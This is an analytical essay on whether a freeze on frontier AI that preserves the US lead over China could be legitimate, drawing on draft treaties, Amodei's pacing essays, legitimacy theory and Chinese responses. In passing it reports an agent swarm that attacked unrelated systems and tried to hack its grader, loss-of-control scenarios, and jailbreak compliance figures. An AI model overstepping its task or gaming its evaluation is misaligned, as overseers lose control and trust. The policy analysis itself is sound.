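# Whether a shared catastrophic risk can make an AI freeze that preserves the leader's advantage legitimate

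## What a lead-preserving freeze is, and what it means to call one legitimate

A lead-preserving freeze is an agreement to halt or cap the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that leaves the existing gap between states in place. Suppose two states are building advanced AI and one is ahead. Under a proposed freeze, both would stop where they are, because if either continued, the result might be a catastrophe that spares nobody. The same rule would apply to both, and the danger may well be real, but the trailing state would remain behind, perhaps for decades. Does that state have a duty to comply, and could it come to believe that it does?

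The *leader* here is the state whose developers have the most capable AI. A *trailing state* is any state behind it that could hope to catch up. In most current proposals, the leader is the United States and the main trailing state is China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that puts China about seven months behind. The question would be the same if their positions were reversed.

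### Freeze, cap and pacing

Under a freeze in the strict sense, nobody builds an AI system more capable than the ones they already have. This is hard to write into a treaty because developers cannot reliably predict what a new system will be able to do before they train it. The most detailed draft of such a treaty comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They would prefer to limit capability directly, but their draft limits the computing power used for training instead.

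Their central rule is therefore a *cap*, a ceiling on a measurable quantity. They set it at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual unit for the size of a training run), slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Further training of older models has a lower ceiling of 10²³.

A cap on computing does not by itself stop progress because, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that developers can train under it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit two years after signature could achieve what would have taken nine times as much computing on the first day. This is why their draft also bans research into more capable general AI. Together, the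 cap and the research ban come close to a freeze.

Whether any of these rules preserves a lead depends on its terms. Suppose the leader is at 100 on some scale of capability and the trailing state is at 80, and that each would gain 20 points a year without an agreement.

| Rule | Leader | Trailing state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state stops where it stands | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Common ceiling at 100 | 100 | free to rise to 100 | can close |
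| Ceiling at 70 on new systems, old ones stay in use | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Each gains only 5 points a year (after one year) | 105 | 85 | 20 |

The first rule forbids both states from adding a point. The result is unequal because the rule limits only further progress, and the states start from different positions. A common ceiling at the leader's level stops the leader at once but lets the trailing state catch up. A low ceiling on new systems leaves the gap unchanged if everyone may keep using what they have, even though it looks stricter than the other two rules.

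Scher and colleagues' draft is closest to the low ceiling, since it allows the continued use of current AI. Yet they list as one of its costs that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Both descriptions can be right, because the United States would keep its better models but lose the prospect of turning a modest lead into a decisive one. "Lead" can mean either of these, so people who argue about whether a freeze preserves it are sometimes talking about different things.

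*Pacing* means slowing the rate of capability gains without halting them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses the term in roughly this sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where it means making sure that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators can confirm it, rather than stopping training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems.

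When pacing preserves the leader's advantage, as its advocates may intend, it raises the same question of legitimacy as a freeze. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He also proposes that the United States coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls, the legal limits on selling chips and chip-making equipment to another state.

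An even-handed slowdown also lengthens the lead when it is measured in time, which the last row of the table does not show. A state that trails by 20 points is one year behind when both states advance 20 points a year, and four years behind when both advance 5 points a year. Analysts usually state the lead in months.

### The catastrophes a freeze would guard against

Three dangers do most of the work in the case for a freeze.

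Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. Scher and colleagues consider this the most serious of the three and think it would plausibly lead to human extinction, either because the systems acted to prevent people from building rival systems or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. It would harm the leader as much as anyone, and might harm the leader first, because the leader has the most capable systems.

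Mass-casualty misuse is the use of AI by terrorists, criminals or governments to make new biological weapons or mount very large cyberattacks. An engineered epidemic crosses borders, so the leader is in danger too, though a rich state with good hospitals and strong computer security might suffer less than its neighbours.

A sudden power shift could lead to war. If one state's AI threatened to cancel another's nuclear deterrent (its ability to answer an attack with a devastating one), the threatened state might strike while it still could. The leader would suffer in that war but not from the shift itself, and if the trailing state gave way without fighting, the leader would have won. The two states therefore share this danger only in part, and a freeze based on it needs a somewhat different defence from one based on loss of control.

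### Two senses of legitimacy

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, the political theorists Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right. A freeze therefore has *normative legitimacy* if it has the right to be obeyed, whatever anyone thinks of it, and *sociological legitimacy* if the states under it believe it has that right.

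A measure can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Suppose a health authority seals off a port district during an epidemic. The disease is present there, the law gives the authority this power, and its officers treat the residents decently. But the authority has lied to the residents before, and they think it is sealing the district to hand their trade to merchants across town. The order has normative legitimacy but not sociological legitimacy. A bridge toll can have sociological legitimacy but not normative legitimacy if villagers pay it to a lord who seized the bridge by force and has never repaired it, and they think it his due because their grandparents paid it.

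Fairness is also separate from legitimacy. The port may lose its livelihood to the quarantine without compensation while the rest of the city loses nothing, yet the quarantine may still deserve obedience while the epidemic lasts. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the standard for legitimacy has to be lower than the standard for justice. People disagree too much about justice for any institution to win common support if it must be fully just, and progress towards justice itself needs institutions that work. But they also hold that an extremely unjust institution has no right to rule. So a trailing state that shows a freeze to be unfair has made a serious complaint, but it has not yet shown that it may ignore the freeze.

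Nor does self-interest settle the question. Buchanan and Keohane use the rule of the road as their example. Once everybody drives on the right, nearly everyone has a selfish reason to do so, and nobody asks whether the rule has a right to their obedience. A freeze on AI is not like that. Two governments may agree that some limit is better than none and still want different limits, at different levels and on different dates. A legitimate rule can also bind a state when breaking it would pay. Proving that a trailing state would be safer under a freeze is therefore not the same as proving that the freeze has a claim on it. (Buchanan and Keohane's own criteria for legitimacy include minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and institutional integrity.)

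On their account, legitimacy adds a reason to comply that does not depend on approving of each rule. This matters more for an AI freeze than for most treaties, because the limits would have to change as the technology did. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of a technical body can change the computing thresholds immediately if delay would endanger security. The change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it, and that council initially has two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Trailing states would therefore be accepting rules that nobody had yet written, and China would be the only one of them with the power to block those rules.

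### Why belief matters in practice

The political scientist Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, gives reasons to think that the trailing state's view of a freeze matters even if the freeze does have the right to be obeyed. He distinguishes three motives for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and the belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. When parties obey out of fear, he expects heavy spending on surveillance and little compliance when the enforcer is not looking. When they obey out of self-interest, they keep recalculating and stand ready to leave as soon as something better turns up. Only the belief that the rule is legitimate gives a party a reason of its own to comply when nobody is watching and it would gain by cheating.

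A freeze on AI would test those conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance, as necessary to any agreement to slow or stop AI development. Verification places heavy demands on the states that accept it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each state would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. It would also have to hand over the code and data for every training run above 10²² operations, and no such run could start until on-site American and Chinese inspectors had approved it in writing.

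A government that believes in the freeze can accept inspections of its data centres as necessary for safety, but one that thinks the freeze is a trick will see the inspectors as its rival's agents and have reason to delay them, restrict them or hide another site. Such suspicion also spreads from one side to the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust one another not to run hidden projects.

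The ban on research depends even more directly on what people believe the freeze is for. Inspectors can count chips, but ideas leave little evidence, so the draft relies partly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers. A scientist may report a secret laboratory if she thinks the freeze protects her children, but she may well think it patriotic to stay silent if she believes the freeze exists to keep her country in second place.

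A state can also leave a freeze openly. Finke assumes that the signatories could not switch off one another's AI infrastructure, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He expects violations to be more likely if a treaty preserves too little national sovereignty, and he recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Withdrawal does harm beyond the loss of a member, since Bexell, Jönsson and Uhlin (2022), in *Legitimation and Delegitimation in Global Governance*, count it among the acts that challenge other people's belief in an international body's authority.

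Believing that a freeze is legitimate does not guarantee that states will keep to it. Galán, in *The Shifting Boundaries of Legitimacy in International Law*, cautions that scholars often presume the link between legitimacy and stable institutions. Hurd concedes that compliance looks the same from outside whatever the motive, so a decade of compliance with a freeze would not prove that anyone thought it right. A resentful state might comply for years out of fear or calculation, then might stop when the calculation changed, and a single technical advance in AI could change it overnight.

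Belief in a freeze's legitimacy may be hard to win in the first place. Coicaud reports in *The Law and Politics of International Legitimacy* that there is a widespread feeling outside the West that international law still serves Western interests first. A freeze that left the United States ahead would face that suspicion even before people read its terms.

### The two positions

The *shared-danger argument* is the claim that a freeze is legitimate because it protects all states, including the leader, from the same catastrophe. The *pretext objection* is the claim that the safety reason is a cover for the leader's interest in staying ahead.

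A version of this objection has already come up among companies. When Amodei called for pacing, the critic Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's own company was winning the race. Karpf thought this worth saying even if Amodei's concern was genuine. A leader can benefit from a freeze that addresses a real danger, and a government in that position may not know whether the danger or the benefit motivated it.

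Whether a lead-preserving freeze is legitimate depends partly on whether the leader gives up anything comparable to what it asks of the trailing state. It also depends on whether leading powers kept their promises when they offered restraint as common security in the past. Evidence matters too, because much of what anyone knows about the most capable systems comes from the leader's own laboratories, and a trailing state needs some reason to believe it beyond a rival's word. The leader could try to provide that reason by restraining itself first, as a *costly signal*, meaning an act that a sincere party would take but an insincere one would not, because it would have to give up too much. It is not obvious, though, which acts would qualify or what exactly they would prove. Even if the leader meets all these conditions, and the danger is real and its fear sincere, the trailing state can still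 ask why that should oblige it to stay behind.

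## The case that a shared danger makes the freeze legitimate

Supporters of a freeze answer that the trailing state and the leader would both be stopping for the sake of their own survival. They think the leader's remaining advantage is no objection, because preserving it isn't the purpose of the freeze.

### The argument step by step

Scher and colleagues argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) before researchers know how to control it, people in every country will be in danger. They do not think governments need to be certain of this to act. They note that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that governments already take strict precautions in the nuclear industry against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A government that takes those precautions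 would need a special reason to ignore a 10% risk from AI.

No state can protect itself alone. Suppose two states each run a project with an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The combined risk is 19%. If one state stops, both still face a 10% risk from the remaining project, and if both stop while a third state starts, the risk is 10% again. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They do not expect defences to compensate, since an attack with a new biological weapon, for example, may be cheap and defending against it may be infeasible. American developers describe a similar problem among themselves. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*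 (2026), they increasingly agree that progress may have to slow, but no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

A freeze also stops the leader, at the point where it has the most to gain from continuing. Some of the best evidence for this comes from people who want to extend the American lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that an advantage in computing power compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, experiments yield better algorithms, and better models help build their successors. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If that is right, the United States would be giving up further growth in its lead by accepting a freeze.

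Supporters conclude that the preserved gap is a side effect. One way to check this is to suppose that American and Chinese systems became equally capable tomorrow. People who feared losing control of AI would still want the freeze, while people who valued it for protecting the American lead would not. This answers the charge of bad motive, but an unintended harm can still be excessive or avoidable. Factory owners do not aim to produce smoke, but their neighbours may still demand a filter. Anyone who calls the gap a side effect should therefore be willing to narrow it wherever that would not add to the danger.

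### How this differs from a treaty that fixes a ranking

Two naval powers might agree that one may keep five battleships for every three the other keeps. Neither fears its own battleships, which protect it and threaten only its rival, so every ship the weaker power gives up makes the stronger one safer. In negotiating the ratio, the two governments are bargaining over relative strength.

If the shared-danger argument is right, the next AI system also endangers the state that builds it, so each government has a reason to want its own project stopped. That reason would not apply to battleships. The limit also does not have to refer to which state is ahead. A ceiling on the size of training runs, for example, would not need rewriting if China overtook the United States the month before signature.

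The contrast is not complete, because advanced AI is also a weapon and a source of wealth, so each state would like the other to stop while it carries on. In a June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement, quoted in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". The argument is therefore strongest for systems that their own builders could not control. If the builders could control a system and use it against a rival, a freeze on it starts to resemble the naval treaty.

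### The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Of the proposals here, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies most on the danger of losing control of AI. Under it, the United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces a ceiling on training runs. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about four times that ceiling and the American model gpt-oss-120B at about five times, so neither country could train another model that large.

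The halt could last for decades. It might end when researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Scher and colleagues also suggest a single AI project under global monitoring as a possible condition. This matters a good deal to a trailing state, because the leader would get its lead back if every country restarted from where it had stopped, whereas a common project might not restore the old ranking. But they describe the exact conditions as open to debate, so a trailing state could not count on a common project when it signed.

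To enforce the ceiling, the coalition would first have to find existing AI chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. It would then track new chips from the factory and check whether their owners were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of the inspectors' work. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because each side would assume the other was hiding chips.

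Most of this burden would probably fall on the leader, whose companies own far more of the chips. Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks, including leaks of sensitive information through inspections, losses to industry and financial markets, and missing out on the benefits of the AI that nobody would build. The research ban would affect fewer people, since they think only thousands or tens of thousands worldwide have the skills to do the banned work. Inspectors would also check the methods used in permitted training runs, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of banned research.

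The draft offers different things to different states that are behind. China would have a veto on the executive council and could check American compliance by its own means. Other states could join the council later if they had significant power or particular leverage over AI development. In the meantime, they could keep developing systems for specific purposes, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would also offer them security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage them to join the agreement, and would consider sanctions if they refused. A state that accepted these offers could make more use of AI, but it would come no closer to building the most capable systems.

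Every reason that Scher and colleagues give for the halt would still hold if the United States had no lead. They list racing ahead while slowing opponents as a rival strategy, and cite an earlier essay by Amodei as a source for it. They would also use export controls, but primarily against states outside the agreement, so if China signed, it would help to enforce them. On this version of the shared-danger argument, any American lead that remains is at most a regrettable side effect of the halt.

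Scher and colleagues' argument depends on a very demanding premise, that a halt is the only acceptable way to deal with the risk of AI taking over. A government that expects quick progress on alignment has much less reason to stop for decades. They concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding the harder limits as political will grows.

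### The statement by AI company employees

A much milder proposal attracted far more support inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures within a day. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

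The signatories ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. A slowdown would restrict their own work, which gives their request some weight, though most of them also work for companies that are ahead.

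The signatories do not mention the American lead, so people with different views of it could sign the same text. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, described the common interest in his comment, saying that in an international race to the bottom, probably no nation would win and everyone would lose together. His colleague Dean Ball thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

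Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording was too soft. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if its engineers disagreed in that way. His complaint matters for legitimacy as well as publicity, because the greater the danger, the more a freeze can fairly require of a trailing state. The signatories' opening line, that a good outcome from AI "is not guaranteed", could justify preparing the tools, but it would be a weak reason to ask a country to accept second place for decades.

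### Amodei's version, in which the lead pays for the slowdown

Six weeks later Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had changed his mind about speed. Since roughly the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, then tried to hack into the program grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

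He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are different, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan for gaining that time has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing whatever its competitors did.
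2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

China limits how far the second step can go. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, which he calls a "grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects those projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If the projects avoided an alignment failure, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily,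 for instance with AI-driven drones.

Amodei wants the lead protected during the slowdown. He asks Washington to keep the export controls and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports these requests, along with the Chinese commerce ministry's verdict that the essay was further proof that America is pursuing "technological hegemony". Anthropic was already urging the government to tighten the export controls in mid-July, two weeks before the employees' statement, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

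Amodei's assurance that the United States can pace development without losing its lead is therefore a condition of his plan as well as a comfort to American readers. His plan has the leader slow down by giving up some of its lead, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft would be no worse if the gap disappeared.

Amodei kept to this position in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he gives three reasons against a full pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the worry that caution would let China win by saying that the United States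 has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. On this argument, the lead is a reason for the United States to slow down now.

### Why a lead might make everyone safer

Anthropic set out the reasoning behind this in its May paper on 2028. If Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A company with a comfortable lead can delay a release and still be ahead.

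Amodei wants an extra year or two. With a lead of only six or seven months, the leader would lose first place before the work was finished. In its paper, Anthropic hopes that tighter export controls and action against Chinese copying of American models could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", which would be about enough. Someone who sincerely feared losing control of AI, and who doubted that any treaty with China could be verified in time, might therefore want export controls as a safety measure. This is the best reason for treating the lead as a condition of safety, and it does not depend on thinking well of the United States or badly of China.

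Anthropic's other reason does depend on that. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. Anthropic points to the Chinese state's use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang as a sign of what cheaper and better systems would allow. It also asks what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like its own Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. The Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

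Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In American government tests using a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These differences are large, but they concern publication and protection against misuse, not who would be better at controlling a superintelligence, and the swarm that alarmed Amodei came from an American company.

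Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that the same systems will obey the Chinese state. This is not quite fair, since Amodei says that a Chinese project might either lose control of its AI or keep control and use the AI for conquest.

Bauschard's point about war is harder to answer. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. A two-year lead might make American laboratories more careful but the Chinese government more desperate. A growing lead is more dangerous in this respect than one that has stopped growing, which is an argument for freezing the gap early rather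 than spending several years widening it first.

### What the lead does to the appeal to a common interest

A trailing state can agree that its own project and its rival's might each destroy both countries. The claim that it would abuse a victory gives others a reason to hold it back, but the trailing state can hardly accept that as a reason to stay behind. If the leader gives both reasons, the trailing state may well suspect that the second is the leader's main reason.

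Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Anthropic is more hopeful about bargaining from strength, and thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. Such pressure might get China to sign, but it would not convince China that it ought to obey the freeze, and Hurd's account of compliance suggests that China would then keep looking for a way out. The Toda Peace Institute objects to the coalition itself. It argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, governance cannot be limited to the democracies, and the power to restrict the most dangerous systems should lie with a body whose legitimacy extends beyond them.

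If its lead were large enough, the leader might not need an agreement. The newsletter article *America First* points out that the case for coordinating with China assumes that China might otherwise overtake the United States, and asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI progress alone. The United States could then use its lead to slow down and export controls to hold China back. That might reduce the danger, but China would have agreed to nothing, and the question of whether it had a duty to comply would hardly arise.

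Defenders of Amodei's version can reply that the parties to an agreement need not share all their reasons. The United States and China may each fear the other's supremacy, but both fear losing control of AI, and that shared fear is enough to support a freeze. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, took this approach before a dialogue between the two governments planned for September 2026. It urged them to share their worries about loss of control and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development. Anthropic itself has argued for a slowdown without appealing to the lead. Its June report, published three weeks after the paper on 2028, calls for laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Goldstein notes that the report's discussion of the problem never mentions the word "China". He considers this an omission because no global pause could work without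 Beijing, but the report does show that the case for a slowdown can rest on a shared danger.

They can also reply that no leader would sign if it had to surrender its lead first, so the trailing state would face the full danger without a freeze. This is a serious point because comparative benefit is one of Buchanan and Keohane's criteria for legitimacy. It shows that an unequal freeze may be worth accepting, but not that safety requires the inequality, because the obstacle in this case is the leader's own refusal.

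The first reply is stronger before a verified freeze than after one. Before an agreement, a lead may be the only source of time for safety work. Under a verified freeze, the agreement provides that time because both states have stopped, and the lead serves mainly as insurance. If China ran a secret project, a seven-month lead would give the United States roughly seven months to discover it before being overtaken. China would have no such protection if the United States cheated, and would fall further behind. Amodei's argument therefore gives the leader a good reason to keep its lead until a verified freeze is in place, but a much weaker reason to tighten export controls on a country that has already stopped and opened its data centres to inspection.

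## The case that leaders always call restraint on others common security

Dominant states have often believed that an order that suited them suited everybody. Writers in the countries behind them have complained of this for nearly two centuries, and their complaint is a better version of the pretext objection than the usual accusation that dominant states are lying.

### Satisfied powers and the ladder

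The British historian E. H. Carr, a former diplomat, wrote the best-known version of this case in *The Harmony of Interests*, a chapter of *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, first published in 1939 (Carr, 2016). He attacks the belief that the real interests of all nations coincide, and peace is one of his main examples. Between the wars, statesmen in the victorious countries said that every nation had the same interest in peace, so whoever disturbed it had to be irrational or wicked. Carr answered that nearly everyone did want peace, but that this hid a disagreement about who should have what, because some countries wanted to keep what they had without fighting and others wanted to change things without fighting. Times Higher Education's *The Canon* (2009) credits the book with explaining why the dissatisfied powers of 1918 saw so little harmony between their interests and the victors'.

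The same objection applies to a freeze on AI. The United States and China may both want to avoid a catastrophe, but China would like to do so on equal terms with the United States, which would like to keep its lead.

Carr thought that privileged groups, including the satisfied powers, appealed to the common interest "in perfect sincerity", because people find it easy to believe what it suits them to believe. This is harder to answer than the popular charge that leaders are lying, since a leader cannot refute it by proving its own sincerity. But Carr's evidence is weaker than his diagnosis, because much of it consists of quotations in which British and American statesmen, journalists and professors describe their own country's supremacy as a service to mankind. The quotations show that dominant powers talk this way, but not how often they were wrong. Other countries did sometimes benefit from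 the order Britain kept, for instance through safer sea lanes.

Carr also had an economic case, for which he cited the German economist Friedrich List. In *The National System of Political Economy*, published in German in 1841, List argued that Germany needed tariffs until its industries could compete freely with those of more advanced nations. He wrote that Britain had built up its manufacturing and shipping behind tariffs and navigation laws, then began to preach free trade once nobody could compete with it. He compared this to reaching the top and kicking away the ladder. His evidence was a history of commercial policy from the Italian city-states to the United States.

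The economist Ha-Joon Chang took the title of his 2002 book, *Kicking Away the Ladder*, from List's image. He showed that Britain and the United States had used high tariffs and other support for industry while they were catching up, and that rich countries now press poor ones not to do the same. He allowed that some of this advice may be well meant. The economic historian Douglas Irwin objected that Chang had looked only at countries that grew rich, so he could not tell whether they had succeeded because of tariffs or in spite of them. That objection weakens Chang's economics more than his charge of double standards, because rich countries would still be forbidding what they once did.

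Kicking away the ladder is an imperfect image for a freeze. Supporters of a freeze think that the next AI system could cause mass deaths, whereas nobody in Britain feared anything similar from Saxony's cotton mills. Britain also gave up tariffs that it no longer needed, while the leader in AI would be giving up systems that it badly wants. The image fits better in one respect, because American companies trained their present models without any legal limit on computing power, and a trailing state would have to stop before doing the same. It fits export controls best, because they deny China the chips while American companies keep advancing.

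### How naming a threat changes what is allowed

Carr and List wrote about what dominant states gain by appealing to the common good. *Security* (Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, 1998) examines how a particular kind of appeal works, a process it calls *securitization*. A speaker with some authority claims that something valuable, such as a nation or its way of life, faces a threat to its existence that justifies emergency measures outside the normal rules. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts this claim. The issue then becomes a matter of security, and the speaker can act in ways that ordinary politics would not have allowed.

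Securitization theorists draw their evidence from how governments and others talk about danger in five fields: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. They deliberately leave aside whether a threat is real, so citing the theory to show that a safety claim is a pretext misuses it. The theory does explain why a trailing state might be wary of even a true claim. Once people accept that survival is at stake, they find it harder to argue about who bears the burden, who decides and when the emergency ends.

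In a 2009 article on global securitization, Buzan and Wæver separated claims about physical dangers to humanity, such as nuclear war, from claims about threats to the existing international order. Amodei makes both kinds of claim, since he fears both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead. China could accept that uncontrolled AI endangers it too, but in the second claim China is the threat.

Events in June 2026 show how people who raise an alarm can lose control of the emergency measures. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) sets out the sequence. On 4 June Anthropic published its report proposing a coordinated slowdown. Eight days later the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order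 and withdrew the models from everybody. The five Fudan researchers joke that President Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read the proposal closely. There is no sign that the report caused the order, but a reader in Shanghai saw an American company ask for a pause on behalf of humanity and the American government then restrict AI by nationality.

### What the Chinese government has said

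The Chinese foreign ministry's reply to Amodei was milder than many accounts suggest. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay on pacing, the spokesman Guo Jiakun told a press conference that all parties should work together on AI. He added that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interest (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). In Wu and Cao's Chinese report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), Guo speaks of spreading "threat narratives", a phrase close to the language of securitization theory. In these remarks he neither denied that advanced AI is dangerous nor said whether China would slow down.

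China's commerce ministry made the charge of "technological hegemony" on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared, although Stan's article presents it as a verdict on that essay. The ministry was responding to three American security agencies, which had just accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale through *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another). According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use, and said the accusation was further proof of America's pursuit of hegemony and a monopoly of computing power.

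In *商务部：美方AI蒸馏指控是推行科技霸权、搞算力垄断，中方坚决反对* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of using the fight against distillation as a pretext for building an industrial monopoly. It complained that the security agencies had tied the interests of particular companies to national security. But the ministry did not reject all security claims. It also said that China and the United States, as major powers, should deal responsibly with the risks of AI, and that China would discuss those risks on the basis of equality and mutual benefit.

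President Xi Jinping had already said much the same in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for constant work to prevent loss of control. In the same passage, he asked countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far and putting one country's security above that of others. He wanted a governance framework based on consensus, with an important role for the United Nations, and warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI".

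### What state media and the scholars they quote have said

The harshest language came from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Its editorial on Amodei's essay called his plan a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Yet the editorial also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. Using that shared danger as a reason to include China would make little sense if the newspaper thought the danger was invented.

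Of the outside commentators quoted in the newspaper's news pages, the telecommunications commentator Xiang Ligang made the best argument. According to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which carried the Global Times report, Xiang pointed out that Amodei says global pacing will need China's cooperation but also asks for restrictions on China's chips and access to models. Xiang did not need to guess at a hidden motive, because Amodei himself wrote that these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

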